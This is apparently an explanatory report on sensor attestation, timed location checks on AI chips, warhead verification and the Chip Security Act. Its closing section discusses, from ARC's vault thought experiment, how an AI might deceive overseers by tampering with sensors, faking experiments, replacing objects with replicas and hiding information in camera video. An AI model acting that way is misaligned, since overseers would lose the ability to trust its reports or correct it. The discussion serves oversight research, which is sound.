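To prove distance, Rührmair and colleagues used pairs of silicone blocks filled with tiny glass beads. A laser beam passes through both blocks and forms a pattern of bright and dark spots that depends on the beads, the angle of the beam and the gap between the blocks. The verifier chooses where and at what angle the beam enters, and compares the pattern with one recorded earlier.

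When the researchers removed the blocks and put them back at the same distance, 8.7% of the bits in the processed pattern changed on average. At a different distance, 36.3% changed on average, and 99.5% of the comparisons counted as clearly different. The precision along the beam was 5.45 millimetres. That would be precise enough to show that an object is still on its pedestal, but the prover needs a laser, a camera and a very steady mount. The proof also measures only the gap between the two blocks, so the owner would have to attach one block to the diamond and the other to the pedestal.

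For the proof of destruction, the researchers enclosed a silicone block in a second layer made of gelatine and glass beads, and recorded the laser patterns before and after. Dissolving the gelatine in water permanently destroys the outer arrangement of beads but leaves the silicone intact. A prover can therefore show the pattern of the whole object, dissolve the outer layer, and then show the pattern of the inner block. In tests, the recovered blocks differed from the originals by an average of 10.9%, compared with about 35% when the gelatine was still on. The verifier learns that the change happened between the first challenge and the last answer. The method works only for specially prepared objects, so it would not prove that a pile of ash was once a particular document.

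The researchers also describe a quantum version, which they did not build. The verifier sends photons with secret polarisations and later asks the prover to measure them in randomly chosen ways. Measuring a photon in the wrong way disturbs it, so a prover who measured the photons earlier will give some wrong answers. The prover would need to store the photons until the question arrives, which still requires experimental technology.

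In all these proofs, the verifier has to prepare the objects and keep the list secret. A "public" version would let the prover make the object and publish an exact simulation of it that runs more slowly than the object. The verifier would accept only correct answers that arrive faster than the simulation could produce them. This would be more convenient, but the proof would again depend on the attacker's hardware being too slow to run the simulation in time.

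### Watching a room by radio

In 2023 Johannes Tobisch, Rührmair and colleagues applied a similar idea to a whole room. They had in mind places such as a weapons store, where the owner doesn't want an inspector's camera but may accept radio waves. The waves bounce off the walls, the contents and a set of movable mirrors before reaching a receiving antenna. Moving an object changes the received signal, as in the radio-monitored server case.

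Before leaving the room, the inspectors record the signal for many random mirror positions and keep the results secret. Later, they send some of those positions to the room's owner, who sets the mirrors and returns the measured signal. If it matches the inspectors' record, the contents have probably not moved. The experiment showed that this could work in a real room and detect small disturbances.

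The mirrors prevent the owner from replaying a recording. Twelve mirrors with eight positions each would have 8¹² (about 69 billion) combinations, and measuring one a second would take more than 2,000 years. But if each wave bounced off only one mirror, the signal would be the sum of 12 separate contributions, and fewer than 100 measurements would be enough to predict every combination. Security therefore depends on waves that bounce between several mirrors and objects, which make the combined effect much harder to predict. An attacker might still train a model on a large number of measurements, so the inspectors should ask for quick answers and limit how many measurements the owner can make beforehand.

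As with the server case, the comparison shows only whether anything has changed since the first recording, so the inspectors need another way to check what is in the room on the day of that recording.

### Comparing warheads without revealing their design

Under an arms control treaty, inspectors may need to confirm that an object marked for dismantling really is a nuclear warhead. An ordinary scan would reveal the warhead's design, which its owner will not allow. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* in 2014, using a physical form of zero-knowledge proof.

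The inspectors start with a warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, for example one they have picked at random from a deployed missile. They then check whether other objects let neutrons through in the same way:

1. The owner secretly loads sets of neutron detectors with a starting count in each position. The count is a fixed total minus the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead should let through there.
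2. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds to the counts.
4. The inspectors read the detectors. If the object is genuine, every position shows the same total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the total is 10,000 and a genuine warhead lets 6,000 neutrons through at one position. The owner loads 4,000 and the beam adds 6,000. At a denser part of the warhead, the owner might load 7,500 and the beam add 2,500, which also makes 10,000. The inspectors see only the totals, so they learn nothing about the warhead's shape.

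The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the owner loaded exactly 4,000 every time, repeated measurements would vary by the amount expected from 6,000 neutrons, and the inspectors could work out the hidden figure. The starting count must therefore also follow a Poisson distribution. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, however the 10,000 is divided between them. If a fake object let 6,400 neutrons through instead of 6,000, the total would average 10,400, which is four standard deviations too high.

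The owner could try to cheat by loading a set of detectors to match a fake, but doesn't know which object the inspectors will measure with that set. If they use it on the genuine warhead, the total will be wrong. With one genuine object, one fake and two sets of detectors, the owner has an even chance of escaping detection once, and less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping it ten times in a row.

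Glaser and colleagues proposed detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles in a gel, so there are no electronics for either side to tamper with. The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations, and a later experiment tested the idea on ordinary metal objects. The method proves only that objects match the first warhead, so its reliability depends on how the inspectors chose that warhead. If they chose a fake, identical fakes will pass.

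### False alarms from repeated checks

Noise can make a genuine sensor fail any of these tests, and rare failures add up as missed replies do. With one check every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 causes an average of about 0.86 false alarms a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 58%.

To reduce false alarms to one a year, the owner needs a failure rate of about one in 3.15 million. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the alarm threshold has to rise from 3.7 to 5.0 standard deviations above the average. The higher threshold makes real attacks harder to detect. If an attack raises the measured value by 5 standard deviations, the lower threshold would detect it 90% of the time and the higher one about half the time.

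The higher threshold may still be better against an attack that has to last. An attacker with an even chance of escaping each check has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping ten, which take less than two minutes. But an attack that is over in a few seconds faces only one check. To catch such brief attacks, the owner can keep the lower threshold and have the sensor immediately repeat any failed check, raising an alarm only if the repeat also fails. If the noise is independent from one check to the next, this would cause a false alarm about once in 32 years, while the attack in this example would fail both checks 81% of the time.

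However, errors are often not independent. Shoukry and colleagues warn that temperature and ageing can make a sensor drift away from its mathematical model. A hot afternoon may raise the measured value for hours, so a repeated check will fail again even without an attack. Updating the model as conditions change would help, but it carries the same risk as updating the reference signal of a radio-monitored case.

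A manufacturer's claim that false alarms are very rare also takes a long time to test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 checks without a false alarm, which takes three and a half days at one check every 10 seconds. For a rate of one in 3.15 million, the same test would take three years. A hundred sensors running side by side could finish it in 11 days, but the test would not cover both summer and winter.

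## The same measures on AI chips and in data centres

An AI chip can hold a secret key and answer challenges itself, so it doesn't need a separate tag attached. Most of the chips that governments worry about are Nvidia accelerators, also called graphics processing units (GPUs). Data centres use thousands of them together to train and run large AI models. An outside party may want to know where the chips are or what they are computing, and location is much easier to check.

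Smuggling is the main reason for interest in location checks. The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

| Stage in early December 2026 | Monitor | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software; visits to customers' sites | Which chips a customer has, and roughly where |
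| Demonstrated | Timed challenges from servers at known places | How far away a chip can be |
| Proposed | Limits on connecting chips; a sealed processor beside each accelerator; taps on network cables | How many chips work together, and on what |

### Timing a chip from a landmark server

In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares ways of locating a chip and finds timed challenges the most promising. They rely on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A check runs as follows:

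1. The landmark sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops its clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. It subtracts the shortest time in which the chip could have signed, and converts the rest into a maximum distance.

This is the distance limit described earlier, on a scale of kilometres instead of metres. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 kilometres of distance.

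In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who researches the method, gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the answer in 4 milliseconds, not counting the signing time, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre. An answer from China's Hainan island, about 1,900 kilometres away, would take at least 19 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler might use radio links instead, which carry signals about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier should allow 150 kilometres per millisecond. The 4-millisecond answer would still place the chip within 600 kilometres.

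The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so an answer that reaches a landmark in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could have come from Vietnam or China. Using several landmarks can narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must be within the distance limit of every landmark that gets a quick answer. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

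Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back over fibre. The method can therefore show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

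### Slow networks, stolen keys and silent chips

Cables rarely run straight, and busy routers delay messages. Both make a chip seem further away than it is, never closer, so a slow network can bring suspicion on an honest owner but can't help a smuggler. To reduce the effect of delays, the landmark can send several challenges and use the fastest answer. If five answers take 9, 6.2, 4.1, 14 and 4.3 milliseconds, the 4.1-millisecond answer means the chip is at most 410 kilometres away.

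Uncertainty about the signing time also makes an honest chip seem further away, by 50 kilometres for each half-millisecond that the landmark cannot safely subtract from the round-trip time.

A relay is a smaller problem for chips than for the vault. A thief's van 150 metres from the pedestal defeats the purpose of the vault's check, but moving a GPU 150 metres across a business park breaks no export rule. A relay from Kuala Lumpur to a chip in China would add far more delay than the landmark's time limit allows.

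The smuggler would do better to extract the chip's key. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a GPU in Shenzhen with a correct signature and correct timing. Predictable challenges would have the same effect, so both the GPU's key and the landmark's source of random numbers need protection.

Smugglers can also simply disconnect the chips. A chip that never answers gives no location, so the scheme catches this kind of smuggling only if somebody follows up on missing answers. New chips are silent for innocent reasons too. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using them as a first line of detection, with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. (A video walkthrough is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage.)

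CSET's cost-benefit analysis also found that timed checks are more cost-effective than inspections, and that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. A few inspections can be effective if the inspectors choose which serial numbers to look for. If 5% of a customer's chips are missing, inspectors who ask to see 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

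### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia presented its fleet-monitoring software as an optional service to help data centres run efficiently. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the US to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are where they should be. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked Nvidia's figures, and that Nvidia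 has not specified a start date, the chips covered or a penalty for customers who refuse.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence gets its data from a program on the customer's computer and offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest of the three GPU generations it supports. For the oldest, Hopper, Nvidia therefore has to trust reports from a computer that the customer controls. The hardware may not be the obstacle, since researchers have already demonstrated timed location checks on the H100, a Hopper chip. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer quoted by AI Frontiers, thinks Nvidia could add the necessary communication through a firmware update without much work.

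The Chip Security Act may soon make some kind of monitoring compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's.

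Accounts differ on how strict the act is. A congressional press release relayed by Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as a requirement. The committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year, but periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Commerce would decide whether chips must also answer timed challenges. Eastland reports that negotiators made only minimal changes to the measures before the leaders approved them.

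Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. The act would also give the Commerce Department two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require those the study recommends, which could take until about the end of 2030.

Companies would also have to report any chip whose mechanism can't confirm that the chip is still in an approved place, if the problem isn't fixed within a reasonable time. Evidence of tampering or spoofing would count as a failure to confirm. Allowing time for repairs would greatly reduce the number of reports. If 100,000 chips are checked daily and 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, reporting every failure immediately would produce 100 reports a day. If owners fix 99% of these faults in the allowed time, about one report a day remains, which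 a small office could investigate. However, the delay would also give smugglers time to move chips before a report is due.

### Attacks on server attestation in 2025

Location checks depend on a key inside the GPU. Checks on what a data centre is running often also depend on attestation by the server's main processor, which encrypts part of its memory and signs a statement about the software in it. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on this protection, each using a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

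| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Access to memory protected by Intel's SGX; false attestation of AMD's protected virtual machines |
| WireTap | Physical access to a DDR4 server and control of its software | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a newer DDR5 server and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys |

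All three exploited a shortcut in how servers encrypt their memory. To protect large memories at full speed, the manufacturers left out a guarantee of freshness. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the connection can recognise repeated values. Old encrypted text also remains valid, so an attacker can replay it inside the computer.

An attacker who has an attestation key can falsely certify that a server is protected. TEE.fail used this to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, which relies partly on the main processor's attestation. It showed that an AI workload could run without the protection the customer had been promised.

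Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia pointed to physical security in data centres as a way to reduce the risk. These replies make some sense for a bank renting a server from a large cloud company, which has guards and does not want to attack its own customers. Under an export control or a treaty, however, the party being watched is the data centre's operator, which employs the guards and has unlimited physical access.

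The attacks don't directly break the timed location check, because none of them extracted the GPU's own identity key. But they are strong evidence that a server's signed statement about its workload shouldn't be trusted unless someone other than the operator physically protects the server.

### A processor that guards the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part system called FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" monitors how the AI accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and responds to tampering, as a hardware security module does.

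In the most ambitious version, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, so it reads instructions and data directly instead of relying on what the server reports. If two countries agreed to limit the computation used to train a model, each guarantee processor could count its accelerator's operations, exchange signed totals with the others and attest that the sum was below the limit. The other country would learn that the limit had been kept, but not what the model was or how it worked. With different rules, the processor could allow an agreed safety test of a model without revealing the model, or block a model that had not passed the test.

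*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report by Petrie and Aarne, covers designs from firmware changes to custom hardware and estimates that such mechanisms could be developed by 2027. A first firmware version is much more plausible by then than a sealed accelerator that has survived years of attacks. The IBM 4758 earned its reputation only after outsiders had tried to break it.

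The enclosure is also harder to build than one for a small sensor, because a modern accelerator gives off about a kilowatt of heat, so coolant has to pass through the protected boundary along with power and high-speed data cables. False alarms are expensive too, since each mistaken erasure would put an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars out of service until somebody inspected and re-enrolled it.

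A more limited proposal is to check how many accelerators are connected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes functions that could verify a cluster's configuration and, if regulators authorised it, limit its size. Training the largest models requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so limiting connections would hinder such training without anyone inspecting the data. It would do much less to restrict the use of a finished model, which may run on a handful of chips.

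### Taps on the network cables

An agreement between rival states may have to cover chips that neither side trusts the other to have made honestly. In that case, the monitor could be a separate device. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, and for this purpose it would sit in a tamper-evident housing that both states had helped to build and inspect. A check might run as follows:

1. The tap continuously hashes the traffic between groups of accelerators and gives the hashes to the inspectors. The owner keeps the traffic itself.
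2. The inspectors pick some periods at random, after the hashes have fixed what the owner can claim.
3. The owner declares what the accelerators were doing in those periods, and repeats the work on a few trusted machines in a room that both sides supervise.
4. The inspectors compare the result with the hashes or, through a trusted program, with the stored traffic.

If 1% of the periods contain undeclared work, checking 300 random periods gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Storage limits how long the inspectors can wait before choosing which periods to check. A single 400-gigabit link carries up to 50 gigabytes a second, or 4.3 petabytes a day. If the inspectors choose within an hour, the owner has to hold about 180 terabytes per link.

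Accelerators often round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation, so comparing exact hashes of the results can fail even when the owner has done the work honestly. The owner could make the calculation exactly repeatable, which would probably slow it down. Alternatively, the trusted program could accept small differences, but the owner might be able to hide information in them.

The tap also misses anything that doesn't cross its cable. The owner could run a forbidden job inside one group of accelerators, lay a second cable or use an undeclared building. Proposals for international agreements therefore combine taps and chip features with inspectors and whistleblowers. Inspectors would measure data centres and look for extra cables, visit chip factories to find out how many chips they make, and interview staff at AI companies. Whistleblowers might report a site that no device covers.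 A state would then have to defeat several unrelated methods, although this is less reassuring if they all rely on the same false inventory.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, while others would need major investment in monitoring equipment. Methods that need no new science may still take years of engineering, and in 2025 researchers had yet to build many of the proposed devices or test them against determined attackers.

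### The dispute over building it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that basic tracking is feasible.

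The Foundation for American Innovation concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to spoof than tamper-resistant hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that the checks are still a cheap deterrent because a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

This argument holds well for an ordinary smuggler but less well for a state. If an attacker learned to extract a GPU's identity key in 45 minutes, the time WireTap took with a server processor, extracting the keys from 10,000 GPUs would take 7,500 hours, or about a month for ten teams working around the clock. Each key will probably take much longer at first, but a state has the resources to practise, and the reward is a data centre worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

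Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, doubts that location is the right thing to measure. A GPU in Singapore would have the same coordinates whether it served an American company or an intermediary working for a Chinese one, so the landmark method cannot distinguish the two cases. The US Commerce Department has dealt with this problem separately, through new rules on remote access to chips abroad.

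Hoefer also expects most of the burden to fall on honest companies. A vice president of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Proof of location could even save such companies work, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that owners could use it to show that they had not diverted their chips.

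The privacy objection depends on what information leaves the building. A timed check reveals a chip's identity and rough location, which may be sensitive for a military site. A tap handles a training run's traffic, and anyone who could read that traffic might reconstruct the model. Hashing protects the traffic only until the inspectors ask for a sample, so the owner has to trust the room and machines used for the comparison.

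Remote control is a more serious concern. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that there are any. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the law by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that rules out interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside an approved area). The clause answers the concern as far as the act goes, but it does not stop a manufacturer from adding such functions voluntarily.

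One objection to FlexHEG is that, because it is designed partly to enforce rules, whoever can update those rules may be able to stop a rival's data centres. A thief who steals the update key may be able to do the same. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want the system to be open source so that each side can inspect it. Requiring several governments to sign every update would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also let any one of them block an urgent security repair.

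Existing chips limit all these plans. Software can add timed checks to many of them, but it cannot add a tamper-responsive enclosure or move a guarantee processor onto the accelerator's data path. Owners could put whole servers in sealed cabinets or fit taps outside them, but this would require more inspections and make repairs slower.

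## Whether hardened sensors can oversee a more capable AI

In the SmartVault, an AI operates the machinery that guards a diamond, and the AI itself may be the attacker. The vault's owner therefore has no record of past attackers to study, unlike a designer who wants to stop chip smugglers. This led to an objection to Itamar Curiel's signing chip in 2022 that better engineering alone cannot answer.

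### Assuming the conclusion

Curiel imagined chips that would be hard or impossible to tamper with. Another commenter in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thread, who was not part of ARC, replied that taking this for granted "is assuming the conclusion". ARC wanted truthful reports about the diamond even when people cannot tell whether tampering has occurred. The AI might know a principle of physics that lets it falsify the chip's readings in a way nobody else understands, and an owner who could rule that out would hardly need the AI's report.

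Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that uses a fact about transistors that people don't know to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person. An inspector could check for every software flaw that people know how to find and still conclude that nothing had happened. Real hardware has had similarly unexpected flaws. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data in many ordinary memory chips, which had been on sale for years, just by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows.

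The objection defeats any claim that a sensor cannot be fooled. It is weaker against the more modest claim that fooling the sensor takes a long time and will probably set off an alarm, because a designer can test that claim by hiring people to attack the sensor. But the designer still has to explain why results from human attackers should apply to an AI.

This is also why Christiano and colleagues approve of adding more sensors but don't rely on them. They say the precaution's success against a sophisticated system would be "at best an empirical contingency".

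They also mention the option of not building AI systems that choose plans by their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. But they fear that such systems may work so well that somebody will deploy them anyway.

### How extra sensors can fail

ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* takes several plans for using extra sensors and describes a situation in which each would fail.

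The owner might hide some microphones and seismographs from the AI, so that people could use them during training to check its answers about the vault. ARC worries that the AI may learn to give the answer a person would reach after seeing all the readings, even when that answer is wrong. This would take little computation if the AI noticed the hidden sensors or guessed their positions from the owner's past behaviour. It wouldn't need to guess correctly, since it could assume a sensor was there whenever it was unsure. A cryptographic tag makes a sensor even harder to hide, because a chip that answers a radio challenge every ten seconds reveals its presence.

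The owner could also train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, then ask it what a sensor that nobody has installed would show, such as an X-ray camera in the corner. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model can infer that the X-ray camera doesn't exist, the description is mainly evidence that someone entered something odd into the data, and the prediction may be useless. Even a correct prediction might not help, because an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds would have tampered with the X-ray camera too, and the model would be correctly predicting a false picture.

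Finally, the owner could run new experiments after the event, but the AI might fake the results. In ARC's most extreme case, the AI has secretly built many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. In a less extreme case, the AI might control the equipment that carries out the experiment or records the result. An AI could also tamper with cameras that it needs itself, by making a camera show an innocent scene and hiding the true information in the fine detail of the video, where the AI could still read it.

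Surprise inspections have the same weakness. One participant in the contest thread suggested rewarding the AI only when somebody opened the vault at an unpredictable time. Someone replied that a replica good enough to fool the visitor would also earn the reward.

An experiment designed by an AI might also tamper with a clean room and produce convincing evidence of a fraud that never happened. To guard against this, the owner could count the steps needed to reach suspicious evidence, since uncovering an old fraud should take fewer steps than staging a new one. ARC shows how this could fail. Suppose undoing 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering takes *N* steps. A simple fraud that takes 200 steps to commit would take 10 to uncover, so the count works. But if an AI spent 3,100 steps on its fraud, uncovering it would take 300. Staging a simple fraud in a clean room takes only 200, so the clean room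 would look more suspicious than the one with the elaborate fraud.

A signing chip makes the complete fake harder because a copy of the chip cannot answer a new challenge without the secret key. An egg holds no secret, so a good enough copy will behave like an egg. To fake the chip, the tiny machines would have to extract the key, or keep the real chip running and feed false inputs to its sensing element. Machines that can rebuild a room could presumably do either, but a less capable attacker might not be able to.

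### What the worst-case standard asks

ARC claims only that these failures are possible. It says finding the most probable failures and estimating their probability would also be interesting, but doesn't attempt this in the post.

This follows the method in Christiano and colleagues' report, which treats research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training the AI, and a "breaker", who describes a consistent world in which it fails. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. The researchers chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to find another. Working through simple imaginary cases is also faster than running experiments.

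No lock or safe would pass this test, though it does allow for chance. When someone in the Alignment Research Center thread asked whether an exponentially unlikely counterexample would still rule out a proposal, the reply was that a proposal could flip coins and fail "with small probability (in every possible world)".

A random 128-bit key passes this test because the AI has the same negligible chance of guessing it in every world. The casing doesn't pass, because in a world where it has a flaw that the AI knows about, the AI can exploit it every time. An owner may think such a world unlikely, but that is a judgement about the world, and randomness inside the sensor can't make it true.

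### The case for extra sensors

In a reply to ARC's counterexamples, one of the contest's prizewinners argued that the number of possible kinds of sensor is large but finite, since sensors differ in only a few ways, such as the type, strength and wavelength of the signal they detect and how densely the detectors are packed. People could use AI in advance to find a set of sensors that covered these possibilities reasonably well. Another AI would then look for the readings most likely to make people reject a plan, and explain in fewer than five pages how to interpret them.

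The argument reduces the problem but does not solve it. If sensors varied in just six ways, with ten settings for each, there would be a million kinds, and the owner would also have to decide where to put them. The owner can install only a few, so the attacker can look for a gap in what they cover. But a thief who uses unknown physics still has to remove a diamond from a pedestal, which changes the weight, the reflections and much else that ordinary sensors can measure.

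The prizewinner also doubted that an army of tiny machines could get started unseen, because a tiny sensor somewhere would surely detect some of them before they were all active and had destroyed it. This resembles the rule of timely detection, under which an alarm is useful only if the attacker still has enough work left for defenders to respond in time.

In its post, ARC discusses a related hope that secret tampering begins with the same steps as clumsy tampering, so an owner could use one to recognise the other. In its counterexample, an AI first commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if it departs from them. Changing any action then leads to no tampering, so the owner never sees a clumsy version to compare. This defeats a comparison between plans, but a sensor in the room could still register what the AI actually does.

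A harder problem is that people may not recognise an early stage even when a sensor registers it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends its operator camera pictures and lidar measurements. The operator receives every lidar point but cannot interpret them, while the drone's AI can use them to judge the shapes and distances of objects. Similarly, a vault sensor might sign an accurate record of the first tiny machines, and the guards might mistake the machines for dust.

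A defence can also be worth having even if it fails in the worst case. ARC accepts that the hopes behind these proposals may hold in practice. Suppose 100 of the plans an AI considers look good to the owner, and 10 of them are fakes. If better sensors expose 9 of the fakes, the chance that a random pick from the plans that still look good is a fake falls from 10% to about 1%. But if the AI has no honest way to stop a certain robber, every plan that looks good is a fake, and the sensors only determine which fake the search finds. How much better sensors help therefore depends on whether any honest plan would succeed.

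Hidden sensors may work better than ARC's counterexample suggests if their readings play no part in choosing plans. Fooling them then doesn't make a plan more likely to be chosen, and effort spent on it leaves less for fooling the visible sensors. However, some tricks fool both kinds of sensor with no extra effort, as a fake diamond fools every camera in the room. Using a hidden sensor can also make it less reliable. If it exposes a fraud and the developers then adjust the AI until the alarms stop, the resulting AI may fool that sensor too.

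Oversight also depends on what the AI can reach. One participant in an Alignment Research Center (ARC) thread worried that copies of an AI, tested separately for consistency, would leave hints for one another. A member of ARC answered that a SmartVault with many actuators seemed harder to defend against than an adversary limited to such indirect channels. The member suggested that if computing on encrypted data added only about 1,000% overhead, developers could encrypt each training example and might then beat any adversary, but said they wouldn't bet on it without much more thought.

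### Limits that hold for an attacker of unknown skill

The time argument for hardened sensors is that an attacker won't have enough time to produce a fake. To apply it to an AI, the owner needs to establish a minimum amount of work for producing a fake that holds however skilled the AI is.

| What limits the attacker | Where a sensor relies on it | Whether it holds for an AI of unknown skill |
|---|---|---|
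| The speed of light | Distance bounding | Yes, but it limits only the distance to whatever holds the key |
| The number of possible keys | Guessing a 128-bit key | Yes, if the key is random |
| A mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly | Schnorr's protocol and most signatures | Probably, but nobody has proved it |
| The speed of parts on sale | Switching off an active sensor's transmitter | No |
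| Human attack times | Safe ratings, seals, meshes and potting | No |

The speed of light is the most dependable limit, because no relay, however clever, can deliver an answer sooner than light could carry it. Many other delays that look physical depend on the attacker's equipment. PyCRA's detection relies on the time an attacker's transmitter takes to switch off, and a cheap infrared lamp switched off fast enough to evade it. Getting through a steel plate likewise takes a certain amount of work, but a more powerful tool does it sooner. An explosive can drive metal at several kilometres per second, which would take it through the 7.4 millimetres of the capacitive cover in a few microseconds. That wouldn't let the attacker read the key, but it shows that ordinary drilling takes far longer than the minimum time physics guarantees.

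The difficulty of guessing a key is the safest cryptographic limit to rely on. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need more than 5 trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key, and one a million times faster would still need over 5 million years. The difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, on which Schnorr's protocol depends, is less certain. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the problem with a known method, and an AI that is better at mathematics than its overseers might find another method. The owner can reduce this risk by using signatures that depend only on the strength of a hash function, although these are longer.

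The Los Alamos team's times for defeating seals and the ratings of safes come from tests by humans, so an attacker who knows something the testers didn't could be faster. The results are still informative about an AI that has to work through human accomplices, because telling them where to drill doesn't make the drill cut faster.

These limits also depend on one another. Distance bounding relies on the speed of light, but it is useful only while the key exists in a single place. Keeping the key there depends on the casing, whose rating is based on attacks by humans.

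In the earlier vault example, alarms on the door, the housing and the wiring have detection chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the guards need 15 minutes to respond. An owner who cannot assume that the attacker will be delayed for any minimum time must treat every alarm as too late, so the guaranteed chance of interrupting the attacker in time is zero. The delay doesn't affect the chance of warning the people who use the pictures, which is still 0.99 if they wait to hear about alarms before acting. But this assumes that the alarms work as well against an AI as against a burglar. If the AI halved each alarm's chance of detecting it, the figure would fall to about 0.75, and if it knew a flaw that all three shared, the figure could be close to zero.

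### If AI attackers keep improving

The best measurements of AI attackers concern software. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on cyber tasks. The research organisation METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate.

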